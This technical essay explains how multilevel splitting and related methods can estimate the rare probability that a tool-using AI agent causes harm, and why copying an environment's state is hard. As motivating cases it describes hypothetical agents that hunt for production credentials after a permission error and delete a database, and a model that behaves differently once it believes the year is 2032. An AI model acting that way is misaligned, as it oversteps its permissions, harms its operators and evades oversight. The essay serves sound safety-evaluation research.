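# Multilevel splitting for language agents in environments that cannot be snapshotted

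## How splitting estimates a rare probability, and why it needs to copy a state

Multilevel splitting is a simulation method for estimating the probability of an event that ordinary simulation almost never produces. The evaluator starts many random simulations, selects those that have come partway to the event, continues several copies of each, and adjusts the estimate to account for the copying. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) traces the idea to the 1950s, when Kahn and Harris studied the transmission of particles and, separately, Rosenbluth and Rosenbluth studied the shapes of polymer molecules. Engineers have since applied it to structural failure, and chemists to molecular changes too slow to simulate directly.

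A language agent is a newer and more awkward subject for the method. It consists of a language model and software that passes the model's output to tools (a browser, a command line, an email account) and returns the results to the model as text. A run is one complete attempt at a task, including the agent's text, its actions and everything the environment sends back. Runs of the same task differ because the model draws each word at random from a probability distribution and because the environment varies. The evaluator defines the harmful event precisely enough to determine whether it happened in any finished run. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose tool calls together delete important data, and also mentions leaks of sensitive data and irreversible financial transactions. The aim is to estimate p, the probability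 that the harmful event happens in a run.

Small values of p matter because there are so many runs. Yang and colleagues point out that a failure with a probability of one in a billion will still occur if a billion people keep agents running. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that rate, a one-in-a-million behaviour occurs about 2,500 times a day. Agent runs are longer than chat messages and presumably fewer, but a deleted database does more harm than an offensive reply.

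Hilton (2025) gives another reason in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work at the Alignment Research Center. A failure that is negligible on today's inputs may become common when the inputs change. His example is a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A listener asked why a probability measured on ordinary inputs should be representative of adversarial ones. Hilton compared the approach to adversarial training but was unsure how good an answer that was. For someone evaluating agents, the argument from scale is stronger. If test conditions match deployment, the expected number of harmful runs is p times the number of runs, with no need to guess how p would change under other conditions.

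### The cost of plain repetition

Crude Monte Carlo estimates p by the share of N independent complete runs in which the harmful event occurs. The count of harmful runs follows a binomial distribution, so the variance of the estimate is p(1−p)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative error, the standard deviation as a fraction of the true value:

$$\text{relative error} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}$$

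For small p this is very nearly 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of harmful runs. An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 harmful runs, whatever p is. At p = 1 in a million, that means about 100 million runs, or about 1,900 years of agent time if each run lasts ten minutes. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the matching figure for p = 1 in 100,000 as ten million runs.

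If the probability p of a harmful run is one in a million, even a very large evaluation of a million runs has a 37% chance of containing no harmful runs, which makes the estimate zero. The evaluator can still report an upper bound, since zero harmful runs in N puts p below roughly 3/N with 95% confidence. But a bound of three in a million cannot distinguish a true rate of one in a million from one in a billion. Over a billion deployed runs, that is the difference between about 1,000 expected harmful runs and one.

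### A product of moderate probabilities

Splitting estimates several moderate probabilities instead of a single tiny one. Suppose an agent is asked to free disk space on a test server, and the harmful event is the deletion of the production database. A run that ends in the deletion will usually pass through six stages: the agent meets a permission error, looks for other credentials, finds a key that works in production, connects with it, drafts a delete command, and executes it. A score function gives each prefix (the part of a run up to a given point) a number for how far it has moved towards the harm. Here the score could be the furthest stage reached, from 0 to 6. The levels are the score thresholds at which the evaluator copies runs.

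Let A₁ be the event that a run reaches level 1 at some point, A₂ that it reaches level 2, and so on up to the last level K, which is the harmful event itself. A run that has reached level 3 counts as having reached levels 1 and 2 as well, even if it jumped there in one action, so each event contains the next. The definition of conditional probability then gives

$$p = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_K \mid A_{K-1}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k$$

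where p_k is the probability that a run which has reached level k−1 goes on to level k. Six levels with p_k = 0.1 make one in a million.

To estimate the factors, the evaluator starts N runs from the beginning and saves the state of each when it first reaches level 1. It then draws N starting points at random from the saved states, with repetition, and continues each until it reaches level 2 or ends. The share that reaches level 2 is the pass rate. The evaluator repeats this step at every level and multiplies the observed pass rates to estimate p.

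Each pass rate is a small crude Monte Carlo estimate in its own right, with squared relative error (1−p_k)/(Np_k). When independent estimates multiply, their squared relative errors add, as long as they are small:

$$(\text{relative error})^2 \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1-p_k}{N p_k}$$

*Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (Lagnoux and Lezaud, 2018) derives a more general variance formula. It reduces to this sum when N runs start from each level and all the states saved at a level are alike.

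With a pass rate of 0.1, each term is 9/N, and six levels give 54/N. For an error of 10%, 54/N must equal 0.01, so N is 5,400. The whole estimate takes 32,400 runs, most of which begin partway through the task, while crude Monte Carlo needs 100 million complete runs. For an event of one in a billion, splitting needs nine levels of 8,100 runs each, or 72,900 in total, while crude Monte Carlo needs 100 billion. The number of runs grows in proportion to 1/p with crude Monte Carlo, but only in proportion to the square of the logarithm of p with splitting.

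Spacing the levels more finely reduces the number of runs needed, but not by enough to justify much trouble over their exact placing. For a given number of levels, the error is smallest when all pass rates are equal. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela, 2018) analyses a version with very closely spaced levels, which discards only a small, fixed number of runs at each step. Its squared relative error approaches −ln(p)/n for a population of n runs. With p at one in a million and a 10% error, n is about 1,400, and the total including restarts is roughly 20,000 runs, compared with 32,400.

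These are best-case figures. For an event with a probability of one in 100,000, the idealised calculation gives 22,500 samples for a 10% error, while Wang and colleagues budget 20,000 per level, or about 100,000 in total. The survivors are the reason a margin that large is prudent.

### When survivors are not equally promising

The idealised calculation assumes that all runs that reach a level have the same continuation probability, which is the true chance that a run in that state will end in the harmful event. In practice, this probability differs between runs. For example, two agents may both hold a production key when only one of them has just read a warning never to use it.

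Lagnoux and Lezaud's full formula adds a term for each intermediate level. This term is the variance of the continuation probability among survivors, divided by the square of its mean, and multiplied by the difference between 1/(expected number of survivors) and 1/(expected number of copies). In the example above, about 540 runs survive the first level and produce 5,400 copies. If only one survivor in ten can still lead to harm, the extra term is 0.015 and the relative error rises from 10% to about 16%, which is tolerable. If only one in a thousand can, the error is at least 130%. This average error doesn't show that in about 58% of repetitions, none of the 540 survivors can lead to harm and the procedure returns zero.

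In practice this can look like bias where there is none, which is usually called apparent bias. In numerical experiments, Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2018), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, found that with too few independent repetitions, confidence intervals from different score functions sometimes failed to overlap, although every estimator was correct on average. If an agent evaluator runs the procedure only once, a reassuringly low estimate may therefore be too low.

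If the score equaled the continuation probability, all survivors of a level would have the same chance of reaching the rare event, at least when runs do not overshoot the level. But the continuation probability at the start of a run is p itself, so anyone who could compute this score would not need splitting. Splitting also needs intermediate states. Lagnoux and Lezaud assume that these states are identifiable and that simulations visit them far more often than the rare event. Hilton's model that changes its conduct in 2032 may have no such states visible to an outside observer, in which case splitting would offer little advantage over crude Monte Carlo. The database example suits the method because reaching the harm takes several visible actions.

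### The family of splitting methods

In fixed-level splitting, the evaluator sets the levels before the first run. Lagnoux and Lezaud make a set number of copies of every survivor, then divide the final count of harmful runs by N times the product of the copying factors. This estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over endless repetitions is exactly p. Copying each survivor ten times multiplies the expected number of harmful descendants by ten, and the division cancels this. The estimator stays unbiased even when some survivors are more promising than others, so a poor score function only makes it less precise. The practical weakness is that the levels may be badly spaced. If they are too far apart, every run dies out, and if they are too close together, the evaluator has to run many nearly redundant stages.

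Adaptive multilevel splitting chooses the levels as it runs. The evaluator lets all runs finish, ranks them by the highest score each one reached, and discards the lowest. It replaces each discarded run with a copy of a better one, which keeps the better run's history up to the point where it passed the discarded run's score and continues afresh from there. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any score function and any number of runs, provided that the algorithm handles ties and the exact cutting point correctly. These conditions matter for agents because a score with seven possible values produces frequent ties, and one tool call can carry a run past several levels. The adaptive form also requires more of the environment, because the cutting point is known only after the runs have finished, so the evaluator must be able to return to any step of any run.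 If the harmful event is impossible, the procedure may never stop, so Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, end it once the running estimate falls below a preset threshold and report zero.

The weighted ensemble, which Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 for simulations of protein association, attaches a probability weight to each run. At set checkpoints, the evaluator sorts the unfinished runs into bins, usually by score, and gives each occupied bin a chosen number of continuations. If a promising bin holds two runs with a total weight of 0.01 and receives ten continuations, each continuation carries a weight of 0.001. A crowded, harmless bin loses runs, and those that remain carry more weight. The estimate of p is the total weight of the runs that end in harm, and it is unbiased for any choice of bins. Liu and colleagues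 prove this for language-model text and have also tried the method there.

Au and Beck developed subset simulation for problems where the random object may be a set of inputs, such as the loads on a bridge, with no process unfolding in time to continue. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) describes how the survivors of one level become the seeds of the next. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes small random changes and accepts or rejects each by a rule, spreads the copies out while keeping them above the level. Webb and colleagues applied this to perturbed inputs of image classifiers under the name "adaptive multilevel splitting". The names overlap in the literature (Cérou and Guyader treat "multilevel splitting" and "subset simulation" as synonyms), so readers need to check what a paper does with its survivors. For an agent, the Markov-chain version still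 requires restoring the environment, because to change one action in the middle of a run and see what follows, the evaluator must return the environment to its state just before that action.

Subset simulation with adaptive levels has a small bias, which Wang and colleagues put at the order of 1/N. They also prove a bound that holds even if the evaluator stops early, assuming that no level's estimate is too high on average given the earlier levels. Under this bound, the running estimate has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding twenty times the probability it is estimating. The bound does not protect against underestimating the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety case.

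### What a copy must satisfy

All the forms that continue runs in time share a requirement that is implicit in their formulas. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) states it for simulated networks. When a run reaches a level, the simulator stores a checkpoint with all the state needed to restart it, and the randomness after the restart must be independent of the past. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) includes the same checkpoint step. For an agent, the requirement amounts to three conditions.

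The copy must duplicate the full state, which means everything that influences what happens next. If an evaluator copies an agent's text, which records that a backup exists, but restores a server without that backup, the continuations start from a situation that no real run reached. Their pass rate is accurate for that situation but can't be used as the pass rate from the state the original run reached.

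Copies must not affect one another. If ten copies of the clean-up agent connect to the same production database and one of them deletes it, the other nine find nothing to delete. The evaluator then records one success in ten, when it might have recorded five with separate databases. One copy can also make the harmful step easier for the next by leaving behind a login session or a changed setting. Lagnoux and Lezaud's proof relies on particles that "reproduce and evolve independently", and reweighting the results afterwards cannot correct the error that a shared database introduces.

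Each copy must continue with fresh randomness and under the true dynamics. A fixed random seed or a cache of model responses can make every copy of a run continue identically. Copying then adds no information, and the procedure reduces to crude Monte Carlo with the original 5,400 runs. Only about one in 185 such sets of runs would contain a one-in-a-million event. Raising the model's sampling temperature or adding a hint to the prompt so that more copies reach the next level changes the dynamics. The evaluator is then measuring a different agent, unless a further correction accounts for the change.

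An agent's text meets all three conditions with almost no extra work. Given fixed weights and settings, a language model's distribution over the next word depends only on the text so far. The evaluator can copy that text, and two continuations of it cannot affect each other. Splitting also requires no changes to the model, which Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela count among the main advantages of splitting methods in general. This helps with commercial models whose internals are closed.

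The world the agent acts on usually fails the first two conditions, and on the live internet it can fail the third as well. A sandbox, an isolated machine under the evaluator's control, may allow snapshots, but the evaluator cannot copy an online shop's stock records, a stranger's mailbox or the person who reads it. Ten copies of a run that is about to send a message produce ten messages to one person, who will react differently to the tenth than to the first. A copy that runs an hour later loads a different version of the page. Any continuation that reaches the harmful event also causes real harm.

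### What researchers have tried on agents

No published study appears to run splitting on a tool-using agent in a live environment. Three searches of the preprint server arXiv for work from June 2025 onwards found none. The searches did not cover news, company reports or the wider web, and an unpublicised internal attempt remains possible. In an October 2026 survey of rare-event estimation for language models, Liu and colleagues also describe no such study, and they call the whole field early-stage.

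Existing work concerns text, or a model's internal activity while it processes text. Liu and colleagues use a weighted ensemble on responses to a fixed prompt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) runs adaptive multilevel splitting on a model's internal activations to search for a rare output word. Wang and colleagues apply subset simulation to attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and score the attempts by the internal states of a separate safety classifier. Yang and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws from an altered model and reweights the results. Their paper opens with the example of agents that delete databases, but they test the method on text from GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. They chose small models because checking an estimator against known probabilities takes an enormous number of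 samples. Such checks would be far harder for agents, whose samples are slow and costly.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) comes closest in form, running many agent trajectories in parallel and resampling them by weight at intermediate steps, much as splitting does. Its purpose is to make an agent behave like one with an optimal policy, and it does not estimate a probability of harm. It relies on the observation that many digital environments permit parallel simulation, which holds for many test environments but not for a bank account.

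*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) restricts its importance-sampling experiments to single questions and to models without a separate reasoning stage, for lack of computing power, and leaves conversations to future work. For conversations, it proposes replacing the human user, the only piece of state outside the evaluator's control, with a simulated one. An agent on the web depends on many such pieces at once, and the evaluator can copy only some of them.

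## Finding out which parts of the state can be copied

Before copying anything, the evaluator needs a list of everything that can influence a run from the point where the copies would start. The evaluator can make a first draft by logging every file the agent opens, every program it starts and every network address it contacts during a few complete runs. This draft is usually far shorter than an inventory of the machine. In *TClone*, Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026) traced an agent on desktop tasks such as browsing and coding. The agent could access more than 100,000 files but used orders of magnitude fewer.

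But the rare harmful run may touch something that no logged run touched, so the evaluator should also work backwards from the harm. For the clean-up agent that might delete a production database, the list has to include the production key, the database and its backups, even if no logged run touched them.

The evaluator then sorts the items with two quick tests. The first is to save the state, change the item, restore the saved state and check whether the change is gone. The second is to start two copies, change the item in one and check whether the change appears in the other. An exact copy passes both tests. An approximate copy starts out close to the original but lacks part of it or drifts away from it. The table starts with the items closest to the model and moves outwards to items that are harder to copy.

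| Part of the state | Can the evaluator copy it? | Usual trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and model context | Exactly | Memory that the agent keeps outside the conversation |
| Files | Exactly, inside a sandbox | Network drives and folders outside the snapshot |
| Running processes | Exactly, between actions | Open connections to the outside |
| Browser session | Approximately | The website holds the other half of the session |
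| Accounts on remote services | Not at all, unless the service offers separate branches | All copies act on one balance or mailbox |
| Third-party data | Not at all; a recording approximates it | Pages change, and depend on who is asking |
| Other people and agents | Not at all; a simulation approximates them | They remember what earlier copies did |
| Clock and rate limits | The local clock approximately, remote limits not at all | Logins expire, and copies use up one allowance |

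Copying the conversation, as in the first row, leaves out the notes, task lists and permissions that many agents now keep from one session to the next. The evaluator may have to save this long-term memory separately. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on such agents and found rollback to be the rarest capability among them.

Only part of a browser session is local. Tabs, windows, cookies and the clipboard sit on the evaluator's machine, and systems such as TClone can copy them all. But a cookie only identifies a record that the website keeps, and copying the cookie doesn't copy the record. The site may treat ten browsers with the same login cookie as one visitor, and logging out of one may log out all ten.

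Credentials are similarly hard to copy faithfully. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, removes expired, revoked and limited-use permissions whenever it copies an agent. This is good security practice, but the copy then lacks a permission that the original run had. Keeping a single-use permission would be no more faithful, because ten copies of the agent would then each hold a permission meant to be used once.

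*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, lists what varies on live third-party sites: page layouts, account history, defences against bots, polluted production data, and resets that don't always restore the same state. The benchmark uses self-hosted versions of the websites that matter to each task but leaves the open web available for searching, so part of its environment still can't be copied.

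An evaluator can set back the clock inside a sandbox but not the one on a remote server, so a login that lasts an hour will have expired in a copy that resumes two hours later. Copies that use the same account also share its rate limit. If a service accepts 100 requests an hour from one account, ten copies running at once get an average of ten requests an hour each, and some will receive errors that the original run would not have received.

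Copies can safely share an item in the lower rows if none of them changes it and nothing else changes it in the meantime. For example, ten copies can read the same manual page, but they would interfere with each other if they all filled the same shopping basket. So the evaluator should also note whether the agent can write to each item or only read it.

The timing of a copy also matters. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026) lists questions that a tool for copying agent runs should settle in advance, including whether a copy may split a request from its outcome, which outside effects the copy inherits, and whether it gets an isolated environment or the one that the original run has already changed. If the evaluator takes a snapshot just after the agent sends a payment request, each copy waits for a reply meant for one connection. It is safer to copy only between completed actions, even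 if the score crosses a level in the middle of one.

### How a sandbox snapshot works

A sandbox holds gigabytes of files and memory, but a modern snapshot duplicates very little of it because it uses copy-on-write. The copies share the original data until one of them changes something, and then the system makes a private copy of just the changed part.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox built for agents. Its file system is a stack of layers, and only the top layer accepts changes. To take a snapshot, DeltaBox freezes the top layer and puts an empty one above it. Later edits go into the new layer, so DeltaBox can restore the snapshot just by switching back to the old stack with a fresh layer on top.

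DeltaBox snapshots a running program with the operating system's fork operation, which creates a second process that points to the same memory as the first. It freezes this second process as a template and forks it again each time the snapshot is restored. In the searches that Dong and colleagues analysed, a typical step changed about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the files.

The evaluator has to restore files and memory together. If it returns the clean-up agent to the stage where it is still looking for credentials but restores only the files, the agent's command-line session keeps running and may hold a production key that the run found later. The copy would then start with a key that no run at that stage had, and its pass rate would come out too high. If the evaluator restores only the memory, programs may rely on files that have since changed. DeltaBox avoids both problems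 by taking the snapshot between actions and letting the restored process continue only once its files are in place.

Copying memory also copies the state of any random-number generator in a running program, so the evaluator has to reseed the generators in each copy to give it fresh randomness.

Dong and colleagues timed these operations on recorded tree searches from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair faults in real software projects. Each search involved about 26 snapshots and 28 restores, as the agent tried many repairs and returned to earlier states. DeltaBox took an average of 10.83 milliseconds for a snapshot and 1.86 milliseconds for a restore. E2B, a sandbox platform that saves whole virtual machines, took 1,072 milliseconds for a snapshot and 425 milliseconds for a restore when the team ran it on their own hardware. Restoring a state by copying the files and rerunning the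 earlier actions took 14.2 seconds, about half of it spent on the actions.

Even the slower of these restore times are tolerable for splitting. The six-level estimate in the database example needs 27,000 restores, since its first 5,400 runs start from the beginning and don't need one. Those restores would take about 50 seconds in total with DeltaBox, 3.2 hours with E2B and 107 hours with the file-copying method. If each run or continuation takes ten minutes, the agents need 5,400 hours, so even the slowest method would add only 2%.

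When choosing a sandbox, how much of the state it can save therefore matters more than how fast it saves it. DeltaBox runs many copies inside one virtual machine, where they share the operating system's kernel and any files outside the task's own folder, and it saves neither. That suits an agent that repairs code in one project, but an agent that clears disk space all over a server needs a snapshot of the whole machine, which is worth the half-second it takes.

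Programs with very large memories can now be copied quickly too. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copied a running chip-design program in 1.03 seconds, while saving it to disk and loading it again took 86.5 seconds. These tests replayed a fixed sequence of tool commands, without a language model. The system needs no administrator rights, which helps on shared computing clusters.

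The remaining local constraint is memory. *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 256 desktop sandboxes, which fill a terabyte at 4 GB each. At that size, 5,400 copies running at once would need about 22 terabytes. Sharing unchanged memory lowered peak memory use by up to 43% in the paper's tests. The evaluator can also run the copies in batches, but any that depend on live websites will then access those sites at different times.

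Copying local state is cheap in 2026, then, and the difficulty for an agent on the web begins at the edge of the sandbox.

### What snapshots leave out

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, compared nine existing ways of managing an agent's state with Planarian, their own system. The columns that matter for splitting are these:

| System | Local files and processes | Remote services | Parallel copies |
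|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | No | No | No |
| OpenClaw | Partly | No | No |
| Podman, E2B, CubeSandbox, DeltaBox | Yes | No | Yes |
| SagaLLM | No | Yes | No |
| LogAct | Partly | Yes | No |
| Cordon | Partly | Partly | No |
| Planarian | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four sandbox systems can produce parallel copies, but none includes remote services. SagaLLM, LogAct and Cordon deal with remote effects by correcting or delaying actions, but they can't start parallel copies. None of the nine existing systems can both produce parallel copies and deal with remote effects.

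The last row is too generous for splitting. Planarian undoes remote changes with compensating actions, which reverse earlier operations. These can return a single run to an earlier state, but they can't give each of ten copies its own account. Unless the service can create separate branches of its data, as the databases Neon and Dolt can, Planarian copies only the local state, and its proxy blocks the copy from using the service. This stops the copies from interfering with one another, but an agent cut off from its database will not act as it would with access. Planarian's guarantee of consistency also assumes that no other user affects the data the agent can see, which rules out most shops and public websites.

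This limit is much older than language agents, and researchers who design crash recovery call it the output commit problem. A computer that recovers by returning to a saved state cannot take back what it has sent to the outside world since then, so it should hold any output until it is certain that it will not have to return to an earlier point. For agents, *Cordon* (2026) treats an external effect as final once it has been dispatched to a service, a user, a network endpoint or a programming interface.

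In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent simulated outside services, including a bank, and restored it to a snapshot from just before an irreversible action. The restore removed the action from the agent's history but not from the service's records, and the agent repeated the action in all ten trials. It never did so in ten trials without a restore.

The standard remedy is to hold back the output. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) proposes this for agents that try several approaches at once. The system would store each branch's outgoing messages, release those of the branch it keeps and discard the rest. But in splitting, every copy has to continue, and most copies can't continue until they get a reply. An agent that requests its order history from a shop cannot take a realistic next step while the system is holding back the request.

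An exception applies when the harmful event is itself an outgoing action, such as a delete command. Nothing that happens afterwards affects the estimate, so the evaluator can intercept the command, count the event and end the run, which also prevents the damage. The estimate then covers attempts, including those the service would have refused.

Newer recovery systems only partly solve this problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several from 2026, including Planarian, and concludes that none removes the need to reconcile effects that have already reached outside services.

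### Ten copies and one refund

Letting all copies use the same live account can distort the pass rate. Suppose ten copies of a customer-service agent resume one after another on an account with a single available refund, and a copy reaches the next level by issuing that refund. If each copy had its own account, it would issue the refund with probability 0.3.

On the shared account, the first copy to issue the refund removes it for the rest, so the evaluator counts either one success or none. The chance that at least one of the ten would issue it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.972. For n copies that would each succeed alone with probability q, the expected share of successes is

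$$\frac{1-(1-q)^n}{n} = \frac{1-0.7^{10}}{10} \approx 0.097$$

The measured pass rate is too low by a factor of about 3.1. Splitting multiplies the pass rates of its levels, so the final estimate is too low by the same factor, or by a factor of about 9.5 if this happens at two levels. Adding copies increases the error. With 100 copies, the measured pass rate falls to about 0.01, because there is still only one refund.

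The wrong answer also looks reliable, because an evaluator who repeats the experiment will see the same figure almost every time. About 97% of such experiments give exactly one success in ten, whereas ten independent copies would usually give anything from one to five successes.

A shared account can also push the estimate up. Suppose a copy reaches the level when it has a supervisor's approval, which each of ten copies would get with probability 0.3 on its own. If an approval stays on the account once granted, every later copy starts with it, and on average 77% of the copies reach the level instead of 30%.

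Both problems make a copy's chance of success depend on when it runs. In the refund example, the first copy succeeds with probability 0.3, the second with 0.21 and the tenth with about 0.012. In the approval example, later copies succeed more often. An evaluator can check for this on a test account where someone can restore the refund between experiments, by repeating the set of copies and comparing pass rates by position. A clear trend means that the copies are affecting one another, or that something else is changing while they run.

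In the refund case, the evaluator could correct the figure by stopping each set at the first success and dividing all successes by all copies started. Over many sets, this gives 0.3. But it works only if unsuccessful copies leave no trace on the account, and a customer-service agent leaves many traces when it looks up orders, adds notes and writes to customers.

Developers who train web agents avoid the problem by not sharing the account. In *AMBER* (2026), each run gets isolated copies of the services it can change, and the system destroys those copies before reusing their slots. This works only for services the developers can host themselves, which excludes a live shop's refund system.

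## Returning to an intermediate state without a snapshot

An evaluator who cannot snapshot a remote service can still try to return it to an intermediate state. The evaluator can start again and resend the recorded actions (replay), reverse the changes made since that point (undo), or build the state by hand and place the agent in it (reconstruction). Only the remote part of the state needs these methods. All three produce an approximation of the original state, and a pass rate measured from that approximation is less reliable the more it differs from the original.

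### Replay

To replay a prefix, the evaluator opens a new session, resends the recorded actions one at a time and compares each response with the recorded one. If every response matches, the evaluator restores the agent's recorded text, and the agent continues with fresh randomness. If one differs, the evaluator abandons the attempt and tries again. Replay requires page loads and waiting time but no model calls.

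The trouble is that small failure rates compound. If each step reproduces with probability r, independently of the others, a prefix of n steps survives with probability rⁿ. At r = 0.98 and n = 30, that is about 0.55. The average number of actions the evaluator must send for each complete replay, counting the abandoned attempts, is

$$\frac{r^{-n}-1}{1-r}$$

| Chance that a step reproduces | 30-step prefix survives | Actions sent per success | 100-step prefix survives | Actions sent per success |
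|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 74% | 35 | 37% | 173 |
| 0.98 | 55% | 42 | 13% | 327 |
| 0.95 | 21% | 73 | 0.6% | about 3,360 |

For prefixes of 30 steps, the overhead is modest. The six-level database example needs 27,000 restarts, or about 49,500 attempts at a survival rate of 55%. For prefixes of 100 steps on a site that changes often, replay is unworkable.

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) uses replay to let a web agent explore several plans. At each step, the agent samples 20 outputs from the model and keeps up to five of the most frequent actions as branches. A separately prompted model scores how promising each visited page looks, and the search continues from the most promising branch, which could be several clicks away. To get there, the program resets the whole website and resends the actions that led to that page. The browser's back button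 would be quicker, but it can lose the scroll position and any text already typed into a form.

With GPT-4o, the search raised the success rate from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted versions of popular kinds of website. On VisualWebArena, whose tasks also involve images, it rose from 18.9% to 26.4%. But Koh and colleagues could reset these sites at will, and they modeled them as deterministic, so that the same actions always lead to the same state. A live shop can't be reset at will or modeled as deterministic. Inexact replays are also a bigger problem for estimating a pass rate than for search. If a replay in a search lands on a slightly different page, the agent may still solve the task from there, and the benchmark's checker will confirm it if it does, but there is no similar check on a pass rate measured from the wrong page.

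*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) adds checks for sites that change. It replays the actions in a parallel browser tab. Before each action, it looks for the page element that the action needs, such as a button, and compares the element's label, value and surroundings with the stored record. If anything differs, it abandons the attempt and leaves the original tab unchanged. If a page has its own address and looks the same after a refresh, it shortens the replay by going straight there and repeating only the later clicks and typing.

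WebOperator solved 54.6% of the WebArena tasks with GPT-4o. On 129 tasks from live websites, including arXiv and BBC News, it solved 63.57%, compared with 48.84% for an earlier agent, AgentOccam. About 40% of the WebArena tasks it solved required at least one return to an earlier page. Adding the checked replay to an otherwise complete system made little measurable difference, raising success on a 155-task subset from 58.71% to 60.00%, or two more tasks. Dihan and colleagues don't report how many replays passed the checks, so the 0.98 used above is an assumption. They warn that on highly dynamic sites every replay may fail.

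Actions that change stored data are harder to replay past, because resending a prefix that contains an order places a second order. The parallel tab protects only the page on the screen, so WebOperator also checks the network traffic after each risky action. If the browser has sent a type of request that usually changes stored data, WebOperator discards all earlier states and continues from the current one.

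Replaying a prefix that only reads can in principle give the correct average pass rate, even though parts of the site remain hidden. The agent chooses its actions from what it has seen, so if the site varies in the same way on the second visit as on the first, the replays that match everything the agent saw are a fair sample of the hidden states that could lie behind that prefix. Any single replay may still have a different hidden state from the original run. Matching everything the agent saw requires a stricter comparison than WebOperator's, which checks only the area around the next click. That check could miss a new warning at the top of the page that changes what the agent does next.

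The more common mistake is to discard the failed replays and continue with the rest. Suppose half the runs that reach a level did so through quiet pages, where each step reproduces with probability 0.99, and half through busy pages, where each step reproduces with probability 0.95. The probability of reaching the next level is 0.02 from the quiet pages and 0.20 from the busy ones, so the true average is 0.11. After 30 steps, 74% of the quiet replays succeed but only 21% of the busy ones do. Quiet pages then make up 78% of the sample, and the measured pass rate is about 0.06. The estimate is too low by almost half after a single level, even though every replay in the sample is faithful.

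The remedy is to fix the number of copies for each run in advance and retry each copy until its replay is faithful. For the busy pages, this takes 4.7 attempts per copy on average. Some prefixes will never replay faithfully, perhaps because they passed through an auction that has since closed. If these make up a share f of the survivors and the others have a pass rate of q, the true pass rate lies between (1−f)q and (1−f)q + f. With f and q both at 0.1, the range is 0.09 to 0.19, so the evaluator should report f alongside the estimate.

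### Undo

To undo the agent's work, the evaluator records how to reverse each remote change as the agent makes it, and later applies the reversals starting with the most recent, because later changes may depend on earlier ones. If the agent creates a customer and then an order for that customer, the evaluator has to delete the order before the customer.

Planarian, from Guo and colleagues, undoes an agent's database changes using a proxy, a program that passes requests between the agent and the service. When the agent sends a command that changes a database, the proxy adds one command before it to save the rows it is about to change and another after it to record which rows it affected. The database executes all three as a single transaction, so either all of them take effect or none does. To undo the agent's command, the proxy restores the saved versions of changed or deleted rows and removes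 any rows that the command added.

Guo and colleagues recorded an agent's requests in 50 database tasks and resent them with and without Planarian, which added 3% to the total time. Splitting loses more time to waiting, because the copies have to take turns on the account, with an undo after each. At ten minutes a copy, the 5,400 copies for one level of the database example would take 37.5 days on one account, or 18 hours on 50 test accounts that start out identical.

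The evaluator would also have to change two things about Planarian. First, Planarian by design leaves the agent's memory of failed attempts in place, which helps the agent look for a better plan. In splitting, each copy would then see what the previous copies did, so the evaluator must also restore the agent's saved text. Second, Planarian's proxy rejects any request it cannot reverse. That doesn't matter if the request is the harmful event, since the run can end there. Otherwise, the agent gets an error it would not have met in deployment, and the rest of the run no longer reflects the deployment environment.

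The prototype covers only commands to SQL databases, and many actions outside a database have no true inverse. An agent can send a second email asking the recipient to ignore the first, but the recipient then has both emails, and the agent cannot make them forget what they have read. A refund returns a payment but leaves both transactions on the statement. Even inside a database, a deleted order may leave a gap in the order numbers or a line in an activity log, and the original order may already have triggered a notice to the warehouse.

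With undo, the evaluator therefore estimates the pass rate from a state with the right current values and some extra history. The extra history matters only if the agent, the service or anyone else looks at it. The evaluator can find many of the traces by exporting everything the agent can read, once before a copy starts and again after the undo, and comparing the two exports. Traces that the agent can't see, such as a service's fraud score, may show up only as a drift in the pass rate from the first copy to the last.

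### Reconstruction

In reconstruction, the evaluator skips the earlier steps and prepares the files, accounts and messages as they would be if the agent had already done the first part of the task, then writes a matching transcript and lets the agent continue. Most of the effort is human work, done once for each level. Reconstruction is the only one of the three substitutes that can start from a level no recorded run has reached, which is its main advantage when the event is rare.

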